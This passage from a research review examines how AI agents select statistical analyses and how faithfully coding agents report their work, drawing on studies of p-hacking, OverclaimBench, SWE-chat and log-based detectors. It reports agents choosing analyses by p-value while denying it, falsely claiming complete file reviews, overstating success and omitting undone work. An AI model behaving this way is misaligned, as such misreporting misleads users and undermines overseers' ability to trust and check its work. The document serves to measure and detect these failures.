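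The p-values that Luna reported across the reruns bunched just below 0.05. Most of the bunching came from changes to the specification, including the measure of employment. The agents used a given employment measure, or adjusted for restaurant chain, between 2 and 12.6 times as often when that choice gave the lowest p-value. They also often used full-time-equivalent staff without managers even when another measure would have given a lower p-value, so statistical significance was not their only criterion. GPT-6.1-Sol judged 98.5% of the analyses methodologically sound, so here too a review of the final analysis would not have revealed the selection.

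In contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5's choice of analysis on the same task did not depend measurably on the result. In one run it explained that picking the smallest p-value "from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It recognised the famous study in about a fifth of its runs, but hiding the origin of the data made little difference. It had also reported significant findings in 74% of the simulated trials without effects, so good behaviour on one task is weak evidence of good behaviour on another.

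An agent's own account of its search can also be wrong. In another test, Luna analysed the immigration data for a fictional think tank. After its first regression, it described running the others as a "breadth check" and denied that the results were driving its decisions. It then tried all six outcomes and picked one because "it has the clearest negative estimate". In the reruns, it was 2.42 times as likely to choose that analysis on favourable subsamples as overall. Correcting for this selection raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, with an upper bound still below 0.05, so selection had exaggerated the evidence but did not account for all of it.

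### What the correction takes for granted

One assumption, which Gunsilius and colleagues call "trust your agent", is that the agent describes its analysis accurately, its code carries out that analysis, and the comparison between the original and each rerun is correct. The method therefore corrects for selection only when the reports are otherwise faithful. In the minimum-wage example, GPT-6.1-Sol checked Luna's comparisons, which reduces the risk of a wrong comparison but requires trusting GPT-6.1-Sol instead.

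The test also has to be valid for the data. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that noticed extreme outliers but still used a linear regression, which the outliers distorted. Rerunning the agent would not fix that mistake.

Nobody may change the prompt in response to the data, because the computer can replay the agent's choices but not a user's. This excludes the common practice of reading the first results and then asking for something different.

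The method also requires the agent to choose the same analysis often enough to measure, which may rarely happen with an open-ended prompt. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials without effects, none of the 640 reruns matched the original, so the method gave no estimate and the researchers counted the result as not significant.

Finally, the agent's selection on subsamples has to resemble its selection on the full data. The theory assumes that each subsample is a small fraction of the whole, but in the minimum-wage example it was 37%. Gunsilius and colleagues give an upper limit on the distortion that comes from drawing subsamples from the same data that led to the original choice:

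√( (m / 2n) × log(1/ρ) )

Here m and n are the sizes of the subsample and the full dataset, and ρ is the probability that the agent chooses the analysis. If ρ is about 7.3%, as in the reruns, the limit is 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual distortion may be much smaller, but the formula does not rule out a large one for a dataset of this size. The simulations used subsamples of 10%, so their good results do not establish that the distortion is small here.

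A simpler option would be to let agents correct for their own searches, which they sometimes do. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples, its count ranged from 6 to 194. A list of the tests it ran also omits those it would have run on different data, the problem Gelman and Loken identified.

Reports often leave these corrections out of the opening. In the simulated trials without effects, Sol and both Claude models corrected nearly all their significant findings somewhere in the report. But across the four agents, only 7% to 25% of reports with a significant finding gave the corrected p-value in the opening, and 31% to 85% gave no concrete reason there to doubt the finding. A checker who searched the full report would find the correction, but many readers would stop before reaching it.

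### Preregistration

Preregistration means recording an analysis plan before seeing the results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues for it in studies where agents are the subjects, because an extra trial takes seconds and costs pennies, and there may be thousands of defensible ways to set up the experiment. Agents that analyse data also have many choices and can run trials cheaply. Miao and colleagues paid about $1.68 for each run of 100 models.

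To check the promotion result, the retailer could preregister a single test in January 2026 of whether sales are higher in months with promotions, then run it on the sales for 2026. The nineteen tests the report omitted would no longer matter, because the new data had no influence on the choice of test. The retailer would have to wait a year, though, and twelve months of data might not be enough to detect a modest effect.

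Gunsilius and colleagues object that a complete analysis plan removes the flexibility that makes agents useful. They make the same objection to splitting the data, where the agent explores one part and tests its finding on the other. Splitting also leaves less data for the test, so the test will miss more real effects.

An incomplete plan may not constrain the report much. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code wrote a plan in every run and then fitted more models than the plan implied, 2.6 times as many on average. Under the neutral prompt, none of Codex's plans had a section stating a decision rule. A useful plan would specify the main model and which results count as support. Someone also has to confirm that the agent had not explored the data before writing the plan, since an agent can write a convincing plan after it knows the answer.

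### Reporting all the defensible analyses

A report could show the results of every defensible analysis instead of restricting the search. Bertran and colleagues want this done for all AI-generated analyses, with the exact prompts included. For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 specifications that had passed review, and 71% gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of the z-statistics, which measure an estimate in standard errors, ran from −5.3 to 2.9. Reasonable analyses of the same data could therefore support either a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one.

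They also propose an "m-value" that shows where a reported result falls in this distribution. It is twice the share of analyses whose results are at least as extreme in the same direction. One human team had reported a z-statistic of −12.2, which had an m-value of 0.03. A reader who saw only the p-value would have thought the result extremely secure, without knowing that very few other analyses gave one as extreme.

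The main objection is that someone has to decide which analyses belong in the distribution. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with extreme anti-immigration views could make an extreme negative result look ordinary without any change to the data or the analysis. The 71% is also not the probability that the effect is negative. It depends on which models the agents tend to fit, and many of those models may be small variations on the same idea. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that language models may share blind spots, so even a large collection of analyses could leave out the one an expert would choose.

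An unusual result can also be right, for instance if only a few analyses adjust for an important confounder. Selection can produce ordinary results too. Luna's think-tank finding had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, but the reruns showed that the choice of analysis depended on the p-value. The m-value compares a result with those of other analyses of the same data, while the reruns test whether the agent would have chosen the same analysis on different data.

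### Agents that try to refute a claim

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) proposes that agents should mainly look for ways a claim can fail. Every claim that rests on existing data would come with the best attempt to refute it, including checks for confounding, measurement error and arbitrary analytic choices. Journals would require a runnable analysis, and reviewers would use agents to try to break it. These checks used to take too much time to require, but if an agent can produce an analysis with almost no effort, it can produce the refutation attempts just as easily.

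Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no correlation. Both succeeded. For each additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood, the first agent reported a depression score 0.045 points lower, with a 95% interval from 0.068 to 0.023 points lower. The second agent reported its result per 1 nmol/L, which converts to 0.005 points higher per 10 nmol/L, with an interval from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher.

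The two results are compatible, although Fa and Culjak present them as conflicting conclusions. The second interval contains the first agent's estimate and is more than twice as wide as the first. The second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect the first found, which is hard to notice because the results are in different units.

The example also shows a weakness in the proposal. An agent that tries to refute a claim can search for an analysis with no significant result, just as another agent can search for a significant one. Choosing a smaller sample or a noisier measure is often enough. A nonsignificant result should therefore count against a claim only if the test had a good chance of detecting the effect. The refuting agent would also have to disclose every analysis it tried.

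A system called POPPER addresses part of this problem. It designs a sequence of tests that could falsify a hypothesis and converts their p-values into e-values, a measure of evidence that researchers can combine across tests while controlling the false positive rate. But it works only with existing databases. In one of its false positives, an agent found a significant association between genetic variation and a gene's activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and wrongly took this as evidence of regulation. Fa and Culjak therefore want agents to design new experiments as well, and would treat an agent's findings as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them.

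## Coding agents' reports compared with their logs

Claude Code and Codex, which analysed the immigration data in some of the studies above, are general-purpose coding agents that developers mainly use to write and review software. Researchers have compared thousands of coding agents' reports on software development and file review with the agents' logs. The error rates do not transfer directly to data analysis, but they are useful evidence because the same models, often running in the same software, write both kinds of report.

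### Files that agents said they had read

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, five tasks in which an agent reviews many files and writes a one-page brief. The material ranges from 100 files of a billing service's code to 519 documents from a software team's backlog, and one task consists of 240 mathematical proofs. The prompts asked agents to state what their review had covered. The researchers also planted one to four defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off.

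Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks. That left 1,140 runs.

The researchers counted a file as "touched" if the output of any tool call included at least one line that appears in no other file, so a search that prints one such line from a 500-line file is enough. Files read by subagents, which are agents that the main agent delegates work to, also count. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). They read every unique line in only 19.3% of runs.

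A language model then compared each report with the list of untouched files:

| What the report said about coverage | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Disclosed the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

The first two groups, which Smyth and colleagues call misleading, make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. The language model judged every incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91% of them. The judge is therefore consistent, but it could still make the same mistake each time.

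Some of the false claims were extreme. Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full, but it had opened only one. The omissions are harder to catch, because a report can leave out something important without stating anything false. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service. It left out that it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not show the model its contents. Checking each statement in the report against the log would have turned up no errors.

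Counting only false claims would also distort the ranking of the models. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 9.8% of its incomplete runs, compared with 59.0% for Claude Opus 5. But in another 65.9% of its incomplete runs, Grok did not mention that the review was incomplete, an omission Opus never made, so Grok's reports were misleading more often overall (75.6% against 59.0%).

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. They probably missed more because they had not read the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the evidence and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that disclosed a gap let readers know the review was incomplete, but they missed even more defects (76.8%), partly because many of their runs came from the proof task, where the defects were hard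 to spot.

A log can also show that a model read a file without showing that the model checked it. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof, some runs restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof, and reported checking the argument line by line. Similarly, if a data analysis agent reports examining a residual plot, the absence of a plot from the log would refute the claim, but its presence would not prove that the agent examined it.

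In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of those that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The number of misleading reports still fell, from about 276 to 183, because more reviews were complete.

The 67.9% is not a typical failure rate. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. The 80.4% is more relevant to data analysis because it measures what agents report after leaving work undone, but it also comes from only five tasks.

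Newer models do not necessarily report their actions more faithfully than older ones. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor in two internal evaluations, one of which concerned how it reported its own actions.

Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the records, though with so few reports the true rate of conflict could be as high as about 13%. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both development cases, but the final file differed from every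 version it had run. A data analysis agent could make the same mistake by editing its script after producing the results table. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes a similar failure in a research task, where no code had computed the reported energy figure.

### Unfaithful claims in real sessions

Yang and colleagues studied SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents, whereas OverclaimBench uses tasks that researchers designed. They compared 435 reports from randomly sampled sessions with the conversation and tool records that preceded each report. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and more than one in 100 of those.

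A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond them. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. Claims remained unresolved when the records could not settle them, so the true share of unfaithful claims may be higher. The developers had chosen to publish their logs and may not be typical users.

To find out what kinds of errors agents make, the researchers used a separate sample of 339 claims that the agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them.

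| Category | Share of claims | What an agent reported | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | 14 pending to-do items | The directory listed 10 |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A new fix was deployed and healthy | The health check was for an older version |
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | A higher default limit would let the user see all findings | The interface still requested 100 at a time |
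| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A program prints no completion message in dry-run mode | The message appeared in a dry run |

Some claims belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The shares describe errors that users noticed and agents admitted, and the mix among the 435 reports could be different.

Agents' overstated claims of success often start from a real result. In one session, an agent working on a plugin for OpenCode, a coding tool, tested it with a mock client that stood in for OpenCode's real services. The plugin initialised in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that it should start normally in OpenCode. The plugin hung when the user tried it immediately afterwards.

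The log supports the 19 milliseconds and the successful test, but the test never used the services that the plugin would need in practice. Yang and colleagues suggest that a faithful report would have included the test result and the mock client, and said that startup in OpenCode still needed checking. Similarly, an agent that runs its analysis code without errors on a sample of 1,000 rows can report that, but the log does not yet support a claim that the code works on the full dataset.

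### Using the log to detect false claims

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to check reports. It receives the complete report and the records that preceded it, but not the user's later reaction. It identifies the checkable claims, compares each one with the records, and returns a verdict with the evidence and a reason. The four categories guide its checks, such as whether a test result belongs to the version named in the report. In one case, an agent reported a list with "infinite scroll", but FaithDetector found that the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button.

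Its macro-F1 of 93.06% is the average of two F1 scores, 88.91% for unfaithful claims and 97.21% for faithful ones. The published rates imply these counts for the 2,356 claims in the evaluation:

| Human label | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful (484 claims) | 421 | 63 |
| Faithful (1,872 claims) | 42 | 1,830 |

FaithDetector therefore missed 13% of the unfaithful claims, and 9% of the claims it flagged were faithful. These figures are more useful for deciding whether to rely on it than the macro-F1, which the faithful claims raise. Based on the counts, about one claim in five was unfaithful, while 37% of reports contained at least one unfaithful claim.

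A baseline comparison shows that the method matters as well as the model. GPT-6 Astra was given the same records and simply asked to find unfaithful claims. It caught 289 of the 484 unfaithful claims, with 78 false alarms. The experiment does not establish whether FaithDetector's categories or another part of its procedure made the difference.

The score excludes claims that the human annotators could not resolve, which are probably among the hardest. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their labels may share some of the detector's errors. Some disagreements between the annotators and FaithDetector are about how much evidence to require. In one case, an agent reported that installing packages had created a certain file. The log showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the installation succeeded, and such installations normally create it. The annotators accepted the claim,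 but FaithDetector flagged it because no later command confirmed that the file existed.

The score does not measure omissions, because FaithDetector checks only the claims a report contains. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to say less. They suggest testing any scoring method on three reports of the same work: one overstated, one faithful and one too cautious. The work deserves the same credit in all three cases, but the faithful report should get the best reporting score.

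### How much a report can leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much coding agents' reports omitted in 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat. In the 5,115 sessions with both a usable report and a log, the average report mentioned 9.4% of the logged actions.

Most of this omission follows from how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions would omit at least 55 actions, or 93%. The median omission was 94.9%.

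The length of the reports also affects a second measure. A language model read only the report and listed the types of action it implied, and the overlap between this list and the log had an average F1 score of 0.20. A list of four actions, all correct, would score 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13, against a log of 59, so the low average is weak evidence that agents hide their work.

The study does not establish how many of the claims were false. In a sample of 99 claims, the language model that matched claims to actions judged 67% to be supported, while a human coder judged only 36% to be supported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the model's estimate of unsupported claims.

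A good summary leaves out directory listings and commands the agent reran after a typo, but it has to disclose if the agent dropped a tenth of the rows, replaced the data, skipped a requested check or tried fifty models before choosing one.

A report can disclose these things briefly. In one OverclaimBench run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read about 100 files in full and used targeted searches on the other 120 or so, and it named the groups of files it had only searched. A sentence such as "I fitted 53 models and report the one with the lowest error" discloses 53 actions, although Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's measure would match it to only one.

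### Reports that follow the plan instead of the work

An agent's plan, like a KERNAUT registration, describes what it intends to do. If the agent later departs from the plan, its report may still describe the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested for this by converting each plan (P), log (L) and report (R) into a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and executing. They then calculated

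divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

drift = (LCS(R, P) − LCS(R, L)) / |R|

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that occurs in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed, and |P| and |R| are the lengths of the plan and the report. Drift is positive when the report matches the plan better than it matches the log.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test. It reads the file and edits it twice, but never runs the test. Its report describes reading, editing and testing. The log contains two of the three planned steps, so divergence is 1/3. All three reported steps appear in the plan but only two appear in the log, so drift is also 1/3.

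In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median drift was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But drift rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports follow the work unless agents depart from their plans, in which case the reports lean towards the plan.

Part of the correlation between divergence and drift follows from their formulas. If divergence is zero, the log contains every planned step in order. Any series of steps shared by the report and the plan then also occurs in the log, so drift cannot be positive. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences and the result hardly changed, but controlling for length does not remove this constraint. A better control would be to pair each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session and measure how much of the correlation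 remains.

The measure also compares only types of action, so a report can have positive drift without containing a false statement. The idea is still plausible and would matter in data analysis. If the retailer's agent planned to keep the 2025 figures for a final test but used them to choose a model, a report that described the plan as carried out would contain a false procedure claim.

### Building the account from the log

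Instead of asking an agent to describe its own work, a separate system can build an account from the log and use a language model only to put it into words. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, describe a system that comes close to this:

1. It converts the log into a sequence of actions and observations, and splits the user's request into separate requirements.
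2. At each step, a language model proposes whether the agent is acting as if each requirement is met, and whether the log contains evidence that it is. Every such proposal has to point to a log entry.
3. Ordinary code rejects proposals that point to a missing entry or the wrong kind of entry. It then labels any mismatches, such as a requirement that the agent treats as met without evidence.
4. A language model turns the structured account into prose, with instructions to refer only to what the account contains.

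The Automatic Statistician also determines a report's content before its wording, but it derives the content from the kernel by fixed rules. Here a language model still interprets the log in the second step and can make mistakes.

Human evaluators rated narratives for 32 logs from agents answering 12 questions. All three methods used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Source of the narrative | Narratives | Positive overall rating |
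|---|---|---|
| Structured account from the full system | 32 | 97% |
| Structured account that a language model wrote in one step | 31 | 55% |
| The log, with no structured account | 26 | 31% |

The evaluators judged 46% of the narratives written directly from the log to be unfaithful to it, compared with none of those from the full system. The sample is small, and the ratings are not independent because up to three agents answered each question. The tasks were question answering rather than coding or data analysis. A stronger model might also write much better narratives directly from the log. Direct generation failed for 99 of the study's 548 logs, in some cases because the log was too long for the free service the researchers used.

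The structured accounts were also imperfect. By a strict standard, accounts from the full system matched 81.6% of what a human annotator had recorded from the logs, while accounts written in one step matched only 6.1%. Yet evaluators rated 90% of the narratives based on the one-step accounts as at least partly faithful to those accounts. Checking a narrative therefore requires comparing its structured account with the log, as well as comparing the narrative with the account.

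The design would need changes to work for data analysis. The system accepts "internal" evidence, which includes the agent's reflections and the commands it sent to tools. To check a claim about procedure, the system would have to accept the commands but not the reflections.

The requirements also come from the user's request, and few users would think to ask for a list of unreported tests. The structured account would include the nineteen tests missing from the retailer's report among its steps, but the language model could still omit them from its summary. Developers could prevent this by having code count the significance tests in the log, as CONFIRM does, and print the total in every report.
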